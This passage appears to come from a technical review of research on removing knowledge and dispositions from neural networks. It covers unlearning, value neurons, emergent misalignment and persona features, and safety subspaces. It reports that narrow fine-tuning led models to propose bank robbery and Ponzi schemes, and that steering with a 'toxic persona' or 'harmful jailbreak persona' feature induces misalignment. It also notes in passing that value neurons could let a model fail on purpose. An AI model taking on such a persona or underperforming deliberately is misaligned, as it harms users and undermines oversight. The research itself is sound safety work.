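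One remedy is to switch off the region's weights while the model trains on some of the text it should still handle well. Shilov and colleagues did this with a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, then deleted the weights set aside for biology. The method raised the computation needed for general learning by about 6 per cent. The edited model needed 92 million tokens (fragments of text) about biology to return to an ordinary model's level, as did a model trained without text on biology, medicine, chemistry or earth science. A model treated after training with a standard method for removing knowledge needed only 13 million. Deleting the weights therefore seems to have largely removed the knowledge rather than suppressed it.

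Ghosal and colleagues use a different remedy. Each text activates its own small subset of a pool of "sink" neurons, while the general neurons learn from every text. The general neurons cannot come to depend on any particular sink, because most sinks are inactive at any given time. In models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on memorised stories and the loss on new ones. The models still predicted new text about as well as an ordinary model.

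### The price of entanglement

Testing how much entanglement adds to the collateral damage from removal requires models that learned from the same data but differ in entanglement. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, produced such models with Shilov and colleagues' method. They trained six 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia and used the masks for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of training. By three measures of the distance between the models' activations for biology and for other topics, the domains grew further apart as masking increased.

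The researchers tried to remove biology from every model with three standard unlearning methods, rather than by deleting the weights set aside for it. None of the methods used information about how the model had learned. The researchers then compared how much worse the models predicted other text once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

| Unlearning method | How it works | Damage to other knowledge in the most separated models |
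|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | Trains against correct predictions about biology, and for correct predictions about the rest | About 4 times less than in the ordinary model |
| Weight divergence regularization | Trains on the rest while pushing the weights away from their old values | About 1.3 times less |
| Representation misdirection | Pushes activations for biology towards random values | About 4 times less |

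This is good evidence that a model's structure affects how much damage an edit does, since the data and the unlearning methods stayed the same. The evidence for a smooth relationship between separation and damage is weaker. The models fell into two groups, with the largest change in separation between 40 and 60 per cent masking. The error ranges overlapped for weight divergence regularization. Representation misdirection did little damage to any model, and the model with 20 per cent masking did about as well with it as the most separated ones.

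Medicine, chemistry and earth science are a harder test, because they overlap with biology and the unlearning methods did nothing to protect them. Separation still reduced the damage to these subjects about fourfold under weighted gradient ascent, but it made no clear difference under representation misdirection. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement without changing something else. The masks separate biology's activations from those for other topics, but they also gather biology in a small set of weights, and either change might reduce the damage from removal.

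### Why ordinary training may prefer entanglement

The model that Wybitul and colleagues trained without any masks was the most entangled of the six. Ghosal and colleagues offer a possible reason. They repeated 100 children's stories 128 times during training, and in another model they attached a random string of tokens to each repeated story. They then tried to find and remove the neurons responsible for the memorisation. Removing natural stories damaged the model's general ability more than removing random strings did, presumably because a model can use its general knowledge of language to memorise a story.

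They also prove a theorem about a simpler network, using the sum of its squared weights. Suppose an output has to rise by 2 for one memorised text. If the network uses a feature that only this text has, it needs a new weight of 2, which adds 2² = 4 to the sum. If it uses four features that the text shares with others, it needs a weight of only 0.5 on each, which adds 4 × 0.5² = 1 if those weights were zero before. In the setting of the theorem, training finds the solution with the smallest sum, so it does not reach the fully separate solution.

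The theorem needs strong assumptions. The network has two linear layers, with no ReLUs or similar functions, and trains with a squared loss, in infinitely small steps, from a special set of starting weights. The weights needed for general ability must be small, because adding to a large weight increases its square much more than adding the same amount to a small one. There must also be a shared solution that still gives the correct output for every other text, even though changing a shared feature would usually affect those outputs. The theorem shows that training can lead to an entangled solution even when a clean one exists, but it does not show how entangled a language model or a maze agent will be.

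### Removing one of two overlapping functions

The kind of unit in a network can also affect how easily its functions come apart. A ReLU unit responds to a single weighted sum of its inputs, while a bilinear unit multiplies two:

g(x) = (u · x)(v · x)

Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, trained networks of both kinds on

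y = x₁ᵀA x₂ + x₂ᵀB x₃

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are lists of numbers and the fixed matrices A and B determine which products enter each term. Both terms use x₂, and the aim was to remove the first term but keep the second. The researchers ranked the units by their contribution to the first term and deleted them in that order. In the bilinear network, they could remove nearly all of the first term and keep over 90 per cent of the second. In the ReLU network, the two declined together. Most of its units responded to all three lists, while the active units in the bilinear network specialised in one term.

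Further training gave a similar result. When the researchers trained both networks on the second term alone, the first term nearly disappeared from the bilinear network within 500 steps but persisted in the ReLU network. The task favours bilinear units because it consists of products, and Nema and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to less structured tasks, such as perception. A ReLU network could also keep the terms apart if some of its units received only x₁ and x₂ and the rest received only x₂ and x₃, but ordinary training did not produce that arrangement.

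Even bilinear units need not specialise. If each list contains a single number, and A and B are both 1, the function becomes

y = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ = x₂(x₁ + x₃)

which one bilinear unit can compute. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4 it gives 3 × (2 + 4) = 18. Deleting the unit removes both terms. Setting only its weight for x₁ to zero gives 3 × 4 = 12, which is exactly the second term. The failure to separate two functions by deleting whole units therefore does not show that no clean edit exists.

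### From knowledge to drives

Some of these findings should carry over from knowledge to drives, because they concern gradient training in general. Absorption probably occurred in the gridworld agent as well as in language models. Other parts of an agent could also come to depend on the part someone wants to delete. The same concern arises when developers add safety training to a language model that already has many abilities.

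Separating biology from other subjects is only an analogy for separating a drive from a skill. A model can use its knowledge of geography without using its knowledge of biology, and vice versa. In the maze, the closest equivalent to these two subjects is the pair of drives to seek cheese and to seek the corner. But the mouse cannot act on its drive to seek cheese without using its skill at finding routes. The fourfold difference that Wybitul and colleagues measured is therefore not an estimate of how much route-finding a mouse would lose along with its drive.

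The removal methods do not transfer directly either. A rising loss can show that a model is forgetting biology, but making the mouse less and less likely to approach cheese could teach it to avoid cheese.

### A costly removal and an undefined one

A removal is undefined if nothing settles what the network should do afterwards. If that is settled but the available edits damage the network, the removal is well defined but harmful. Research on removing knowledge usually has a clear standard, a model that never trained on the unwanted material, so an edit can have a well-defined aim even if it falls far short. Ghosal and colleagues use this standard in their theory, and Wybitul and colleagues stop unlearning soon after the loss on biology passes that of a model trained without biology.

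The same standard gives an absurd result for the maze mouse. Its only reward came from reaching cheese, so a mouse that had never earned that reward would not have learned to find routes either. An agent trained to seek ten objects is an easier case, because researchers can compare the edited agent with one trained to seek only the other nine. But the comparison agent may never have learned to recognise the tenth object, so the comparison does not settle whether the edited agent should still recognise it.

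Another way to specify the result is to list what the agent should still be able to do. *The Ups and Downs of Backprop Weights* (Chindemi and Grewe, 2026) proposes a test of this kind for whether a part of a network's function has its own set of weights. Ablating those weights should impair that part and leave unrelated parts largely intact, and this should hold in different contexts. The paper's example is a network that recognises objects and estimates motion, two abilities that an experimenter can score separately. If no set of weights passes the test, the abilities are entangled, and removing one impairs the other.

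In the small network whose cheese detector feeds only an approach score, the test cannot separate wanting cheese from recognising it, however precise the edit. If the detector also feeds a report of the cheese's location, an experimenter can require edits to preserve that report and measure how much of it each edit destroys.

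## Value signals and dispositions in language models

Developers train most language models without gradient routing, so changing a model's dispositions requires finding the relevant part after training. In these models, researchers have found candidate neurons that estimate success and candidate directions that carry a harmful disposition. They have also looked for a region that holds only safe conduct, but found no candidates. These results seem to conflict on whether a disposition can be separated from a model's abilities.

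### Neurons that predict a correct answer

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked inside language models solving maths problems for information about whether they would succeed. At each layer, a language model has a long list of numbers for each token. This list is called the token's hidden state, and Xu and colleagues call each entry a neuron. They trained a probe, a small two-layer network, to predict from one layer's hidden state whether the model's final answer would be correct.

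The probe estimates the value of a partial solution s,

V(s) = E[r | s]

where r is 1 if the finished answer is correct and 0 if it is not. It learns by temporal-difference training, which penalises it when successive estimates disagree. If the estimate is 0.6 before a step in the solution and 0.9 after it, the temporal-difference error is about 0.3, and training adjusts the probe to shrink such gaps. At the end of the answer, the same rule compares the last estimate with the actual result.

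Xu and colleagues then ranked the neurons by the total size of the weights connecting each one to the probe, and removed the lowest-ranked from the probe's input. The probe predicted success about as well from fewer than 1 per cent of the neurons as from all of them. The researchers call the remaining neurons value neurons.

The probe's predictions are only modestly accurate when it uses just the hidden state at the end of the question. Xu and colleagues measure them by AUC, the chance that the probe gives a higher estimate to a question the model will get right than to one it will get wrong. Guessing scores 0.5. Across four models and two sets of questions, the value neurons scored 0.67 on average, while the length of the question alone scored 0.62. For one of the models, length did better than the value neurons on both sets. The probe may therefore be partly detecting how hard the question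 looks. Its predictions are better when it uses the hidden state at the end of the model's answer, where the AUC was mostly above 0.8.

### Zeroing the value neurons

Xu and colleagues tested whether the model uses these neurons by setting the top-ranked 1 per cent in a single layer to zero. The model had 7 billion parameters and had learned through reinforcement learning to solve maths problems. With no neurons set to zero, it solved 75.2 per cent of MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems.

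| Layer edited | Value neurons | Random neurons | Neurons from a next-token probe | Neurons chosen by Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |

The next-token probe had the same design but learned to predict the next token instead of success. Wanda, a method for shrinking networks, ranks their parts by the sizes of both weights and activations. Zeroing the value neurons did far more damage in every layer than zeroing the neurons selected by either of these controls, and zeroing random neurons made almost no difference.

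The damage was also uneven across tasks. In layer 2, the edit lowered accuracy on school maths problems from 93.0 to 52.8 per cent, and on science questions from 82.2 to 66.2 per cent. On two tests of factual recall, accuracy rose from 42.6 to 46.2 per cent on one and fell from 27.2 to 24.2 per cent on the other. Xu and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that the neurons are related specifically to reward.

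That conclusion calls for caution. The recall results come from layer 2, where the edit did the least harm to maths, so the same edit in layer 5 might harm recall. Reasoning problems also need longer answers, which give small errors more chances to matter, so general damage could look like damage to reasoning. For example, if the edit added a 0.5 per cent chance at every word of an error that ruins the answer, a five-word answer would avoid such errors 97.5 per cent of the time, but a 200-word solution would avoid them only about 37 per cent of the time.

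Xu and colleagues also caution that a probe trained on a different sample of the model's answers might select different neurons, and that the selected neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. A large activation can matter for reasons unrelated to reward, because each layer of the model divides its input by the overall size of the hidden state. If the hidden state were (100, 1, 1), dividing by its root mean square would turn each 1 into about 0.02. If an experimenter set the 100 to zero, each 1 would become about 1.2, some 70 times as large, and the later layers would receive values unlike any in training.

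Large activations do not seem to be the whole explanation in layer 2. Zeroing neurons chosen for their massive activations left accuracy on MATH500 at 76.0 per cent. Zeroing "rogue dimensions", a few entries known to dominate comparisons between hidden states, lowered it only to 65.8 per cent. Xu and colleagues still list the problem as unresolved. They also thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication that improved their understanding of the results, but don't describe its findings there.

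A stricter control would be a different edit that does as much general damage. Kong and colleagues (2026) used such a control to study grammar in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*. They suppressed negative inputs to a small group of neurons, then compared the results with those of a control edit that worsened the model's overall prediction of text by the same amount. The edit to the chosen neurons did more damage to grammar, while the control edit did more damage on tests unrelated to grammar. Overall damage cannot explain this double dissociation, though the result does not prove that the model has separate modules. Comparing value neurons with random ones does not rule out overall damage, because the random edits did almost none.

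### Why an estimate of success is not yet a drive

Even if the value neurons carry an estimate of success, the estimate alone would not make the model seek correct answers. A model might estimate its chance of success at 0.9 on an easy question and 0.3 on a hard one, and answer both the same way. The estimate would become part of a drive if the model chose a next step estimated at 0.6 over one estimated at 0.3 because its estimate was higher. A model that always chose the step with the lower estimate could use the same neurons to fail on purpose.

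MuZero's value estimates were part of its drive because its search favoured moves with high estimates. Xu and colleagues built something similar around a language model. They identified "dopamine neurons", from which a second probe predicts the temporal-difference error, or how much a step has improved the chance of success. At the end of each paragraph of a solution, the model wrote four candidates for the next one, and the researchers kept the candidate the probe scored highest. Accuracy on MATH500 averaged 72.3 per cent over three models, compared with 66.1 per cent when they picked candidates at random. The search procedure supplied the preference for success, and it isn't clear that the model has such a preference when it writes without the search.

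Reinforcement learning did not create most of this signal either. Xu and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter model with the model it came from, before any reinforcement learning on maths. When 1 per cent of neurons are selected in each model, the overlap they report implies that the two sets share roughly 44 per cent of their members, compared with about 1 per cent by chance. The model seems to have largely learned to estimate success from text, so this looks more like a skill than a drive that reward built.

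The fall in accuracy could come from losing either the drive for correct answers or the reasoning that drive uses. A model that had lost only the drive should still be able to find correct answers for another purpose. An experimenter could test this by asking the edited model to choose a wrong answer on purpose. With four options, a model that can still work out the right answer should succeed nearly every time, whereas guessing would succeed about 75 per cent of the time. If the edited model succeeded only about 75 per cent of the time, the edit probably destroyed the reasoning.

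### A harmful disposition from narrow training

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this change in the model's tendencies emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by fine-tuning on incorrect advice about health, law and other subjects. In one example, a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, and the ideas from a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on incorrect car maintenance advice included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Fine-tuning on correct advice did not have this effect.

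This disposition is less like a drive than the mouse's pursuit of cheese is, because it has no single target. But removing it poses the same problem. The model uses much of the same knowledge and fluency to suggest a Ponzi scheme as to suggest freelance work, and the aim is to change which one it suggests without damaging that knowledge or fluency.

Wang and colleagues looked for the change in the model's activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, like those tried on the Heist agent, to express the activations halfway through GPT-4o as a combination of features from a set of 2.1 million. Each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. They measured how active each feature was on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and selected the 1,000 whose activity rose most. They then steered the model with each of these features' directions and kept the ten that most strongly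 controlled misalignment.

The strongest of the ten represents what they call a toxic persona, and it was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. By contrast, adding the mouse's cheese vector had no noticeable effect.

Other researchers found directions like these without a sparse autoencoder. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) cites work including *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo and colleagues, 2025) and *Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025). According to its summary of this work, the representations of emergent misalignment converge when models learn from bad advice on different subjects. A common direction would help to explain why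 training on bad advice about car maintenance changes what a model says about money.

### Turning the disposition up and down

Vetter and colleagues repeated much of Wang and colleagues' work using four models with public weights. They fine-tuned two copies of each model on the same subject, one on good answers and one on subtly harmful ones, and compared the activity of each feature in the two copies. Changes that come only from training on medicine or law should largely cancel out in this comparison.

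Each copy answered eight open-ended questions 30 times, giving 240 answers in most cases. Another language model graded every answer for alignment and coherence. Between 16.7 and 35.0 per cent of answers were misaligned after the harmful training, compared with at most one in 240 after the good training.

The researchers then steered with about 30 features per model, chosen because their descriptions suggested a link with harmful conduct or with safety. A fifth of these features made a well-behaved model misaligned. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Google's Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62.1 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35.0 per cent from the harmful training. In the other three models, the chosen features produced misaligned answers 2.2 to 4.6 per cent of the time on average, while features drawn at random from those whose activity had changed most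 averaged at most 0.2 per cent. The effect therefore depends on the particular feature, not just on disturbing the activations.

Subtracting features from the misaligned copies also worked, but less consistently. In Gemma 2 9B, subtracting one feature lowered the rate to about 1 per cent (two or three answers in 240), whatever the subject of the harmful training. Adding safety-related features that the harmful training had made less active worked about as well. But the features that were best at causing misalignment in Gemma 2 and in Qwen 2.5 7B did not suppress it across all the subjects.

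This failure makes sense if several features can each produce harmful answers. Suppose a model answers harmfully whenever the total from features A and B exceeds 4, and both start at 0. Adding 5 to either one causes misalignment. If fine-tuning raised B to 5, subtracting 5 from B removes the misalignment. But if A can't go below 0, subtracting from A does nothing, even though adding 5 to A would have caused the same harmful answers. Vetter and colleagues similarly suggest that suppression works best when the feature matches the mechanism behind the model's own misalignment. A direction that can produce a disposition is therefore not necessarily the one the model uses.

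The strength of the steering also matters. If fine-tuning raised a model's activation along a direction from 0 to 3, subtracting 3 returns it to 0, but subtracting 5 takes it to −2, which might give the model the opposite tendency. The cheese vector had this effect on one of the maze agents, making it weakly avoid cheese.

### Coherence as a test of ability

Wang and colleagues chose a steering strength that kept incoherent answers to 10 per cent or less, and Vetter and colleagues used the same limit when they induced misalignment. Vetter and colleagues count an answer as misaligned only if it is reasonably coherent, so without the limit, an edit that turned every answer into nonsense would appear to eliminate misalignment.

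A limit on incoherence is still a weak test of whether the model has kept its abilities. A model could write fluent, harmless answers after losing the ability to solve equations or remember dates. Most questions used to detect misalignment ask for opinions, plans or advice, and few have a correct answer that would reveal such a loss. Accuracy on maths and factual recall during steering would be better evidence, as would the kind of recognition tests needed for the maze mouse. For example, the steered model should still be able to identify which of two pieces of medical advice is dangerous.

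Wang and colleagues also took a model that had become misaligned by learning to write insecure code and fully suppressed the misalignment by fine-tuning it on 200 harmless examples. Training on so few examples is unlikely to have rebuilt a large part of the model's abilities, which is some evidence that the harmful disposition was a small change to an otherwise intact model. The retraining may not have erased that change, though, since it could instead have added something that opposes it.

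### Knowing about villains and answering like one

The persona features probably existed before the harmful training. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on text from GPT-4o's original training because they expected the important representations to form there. They also produced emergent misalignment by reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each answer instead of an example to copy. A score carries much less information than a written answer, so they suggest that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

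A model needs such a representation for legitimate tasks, such as continuing a story in which a villain speaks or recognising that a speech is cruel. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the features that cause misalignment, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. These features may therefore work like the detector with two readouts in the small cheese network. The language model may use them both to recognise or portray a kind of character and to answer the user as that character would.

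One of their experiments partly separates these uses. Fine-tuning a model on questions and answers that a language model had written from the web documents reliably caused emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning it on the documents themselves did not. Practice at predicting text about villains was apparently not enough to make the model answer like a villain. Vetter and colleagues caution that either the question-and-answer format or the machine-written style could be responsible, so the experiment does not yet cleanly separate knowledge from disposition.

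Subtracting the feature everywhere could damage both uses. An experimenter could test this by asking the steered model to write a villain's speech for a play. If the speech was convincing and the model still gave its users honest advice, the edit would have changed the disposition and left the skill intact. If the model's villains became kind, the edit would have damaged the skill, much as subtracting the cheese vector probably kept the mouse from seeing the cheese. It would then be better to edit later in the network, where the model turns its representation of a character into its own answer.

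### A search for a safety subspace

The evidence against separability comes from a study of the opposite disposition, the tendency to answer safely. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) asked whether some set of directions holds only information about safe conduct. Several proposed defences depend on such directions, aiming to filter out any part of a fine-tuning change that would make the model less safe.

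The researchers started with the alignment update, the difference between a model's weights before and after the training that teaches it to be helpful and harmless:

Δ = W_aligned − W_base

For each weight matrix, singular value decomposition splits this difference into perpendicular directions, ordered from the largest change to the smallest. The top directions are the candidates for a safety subspace. Any later change to the weights then divides into a part that lies along those directions and a part that doesn't. If the only top direction were (1, 0), a later change of (3, 4) would divide into (3, 0) and (0, 4). The first part would have 3² / (3² + 4²) = 36 per cent of the change's squared size, which Ponkshe and colleagues call its energy.

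They fine-tuned copies of five models on either maths problems or harmful answers. If the top directions were specific to safety, the change from training on harmful answers should lie along them more than the change from training on maths does. They found no such difference. The energy along the top directions grew in proportion to the number of directions included, as it did for random directions.

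The top directions affected behaviour more strongly than random ones. The table shows results for three of the models when the researchers kept only the part of each change that lay along a quarter of the directions. Harm scores run from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful.

| Model | Measure | Before the change | Full change | Top quarter of directions | Random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Maths accuracy | 47% | 61% | 53% | 50% |
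| | Harm score | 1.55 | 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.65 |
| Llama 2 7B | Maths accuracy | 20% | 30% | 24% | 23% |
| | Harm score | 1.74 | 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Maths accuracy | 74% | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| | Harm score | 1.30 | 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.40 |

In the smallest of these models, the top directions preserved about 43 per cent of the gain in maths and 46 per cent of the rise in harm, roughly twice as much as random directions did in both cases. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change along these directions has a large effect, whether it makes the model more useful or more harmful.

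The two larger models fit this conclusion less well. In Llama 2 7B, the top directions preserved 36 per cent of the rise in harm, compared with 10 per cent for random directions. The gap was smaller for the gain in maths, at 40 per cent compared with 30. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the top directions preserved more of the harm than random directions did, but none of the gain in maths. These results suggest that the top directions may not amplify both kinds of behaviour equally in every model, but they aren't good evidence for a safety subspace, because differences of one percentage point in maths may be noise.

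Ponkshe and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of maths and harmful answers, then tried to filter out the harm by removing the part of the change along the top directions, but harm and skill at maths fell together. Removing the top directions reduced skill at maths more than removing random ones did, and reduced harm at about the same rate, so the filter had no advantage.

The filter did not damage abilities the models already had. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the scores of the two models the researchers checked stayed within about a percentage point whatever was removed. The collateral damage from removing harm was therefore a loss of newly learned maths, whereas someone deleting an established drive would fear losing older abilities.

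### How much overlap can show

The top directions might be the wrong candidates, so Ponkshe and colleagues also compared whole changes with one another. They measured how much the main directions of one change overlap with those of another. For two single directions, the measure is the squared cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are parallel, 0.25 at 60 degrees and 0 at right angles.

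The weight updates from harmful training and maths training overlapped more than any other pair. If safe conduct had its own region of the weights, alignment training and harmful training should both change that region, in opposite ways, and so overlap more with each other than with maths training. When the researchers replaced the alignment update with one from training on safe answers alone, the new update overlapped most with the maths update. All of the pairs overlapped more than random directions would.

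This is good evidence that these kinds of training change many of the same parts of a model, but weaker evidence that no edit could separate them. Suppose harmful training and maths training each have ten main directions. They share nine, and the remaining two are at right angles to each other and to the shared nine. The overlap is 0.9, yet an edit could remove the direction unique to harmful training without touching anything that the maths training changed. Whether this would make the model safe depends on what that direction does, which the overlap does not measure.

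Ponkshe and colleagues ran a similar test on activations. They gave the models maths questions and two sets of harmful prompts, and compared the main directions in the resulting hidden states. The directions from the two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with those from the maths questions. The researchers infer that the models process harmful and harmless prompts through broadly the same representations.

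But the overlap can be complete even when one coordinate of the hidden state separates the two kinds of prompt perfectly. Suppose harmful prompts produce the hidden states (5, 1) and (−5, 1), while harmless ones produce (5, −1) and (−5, −1). Both pairs vary mostly along the first axis, and their second coordinates have the same size, so their main directions are identical and the overlap is 1. Yet the second coordinate is positive for harmful prompts and negative for harmless ones, and adding 2 to it turns a harmless state into a harmful one. Steering vectors often use this kind of difference between averages, which an overlap between main directions can miss.

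### Whether the findings conflict

Ponkshe and colleagues say that their results are compatible with the success of steering. They accept that researchers can find directions in a given model along which small changes strongly affect safe behavior. They deny that these directions form a region specific to safety that someone could edit or protect without affecting useful abilities, and that would stay the same as the model learned more. Wang and colleagues did not need to show that such a region exists, because suppressing emergent misalignment requires only one direction that works in the models they have.

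The edits also differ in size and kind. Ponkshe and colleagues removed or kept a quarter of the directions in a weight matrix at once, which can mean hundreds of directions, while a steering vector is a single direction in the activations. A coarse edit may fail where a finer one succeeds, as happened in language models with circuits made of whole blocks and circuits made of single neurons.

The point in training at which a model acquires a disposition could also matter. Emergent misalignment appears after brief fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, when the model already has its abilities. Alignment training teaches a model to be harmless at the same time as it teaches it to follow instructions, so the two have more opportunity to become entangled. This could explain why the harmful disposition is easier to remove than the safe one.

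One of Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments seems to count against this explanation. They fine-tuned base models on safe answers alone, with no general training in following instructions, and the resulting directions were no more specific to safety. But this training lowered the harm score of Llama 2 7B only from 4.27 to 3.54, while full alignment training had lowered it to 1.74. Because the model had barely acquired the disposition, failing to find a separate direction for it is weak evidence that none exists. They also trained one of the smaller models for safety with a method that learns from comparisons between answers, and again found no separate region.

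The persona features also complicate the explanation. If they formed during the original training, then the representation that carries the harmful disposition formed as early as many of the model's abilities, and only its level of activity changed late. Brief training may be easy to reverse because it mostly strengthens a representation the model already had, much as a single offset changed the Heist agent's target. A disposition that required new computations might be harder to remove, even if the model acquired it just as late.

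The signal carried by the value neurons was largely present before reinforcement learning on maths, and zeroing these neurons severely damaged reasoning. If they carry an estimate that the model needs to reason, deleting them to remove a drive for correct answers would also remove much of the reasoning skill. In that case, the skill would be entangled with something that only resembles a drive.

These studies can't isolate the effect of timing, because they compare different dispositions, models and edits. In a direct test, an experimenter would train two copies of a model on the same examples of an unwanted but harmless habit, such as recommending one brand of tea. One copy would get the examples throughout its training, and the other would get them only at the end. Once both had the habit to the same degree, the experimenter would remove it from each by the same method and compare the loss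 of other abilities, as Wybitul and colleagues did for knowledge of biology. If timing matters, the first copy should lose more of its other abilities. The experimenter should also check that both copies can still recognise the brand and describe its tea when asked.
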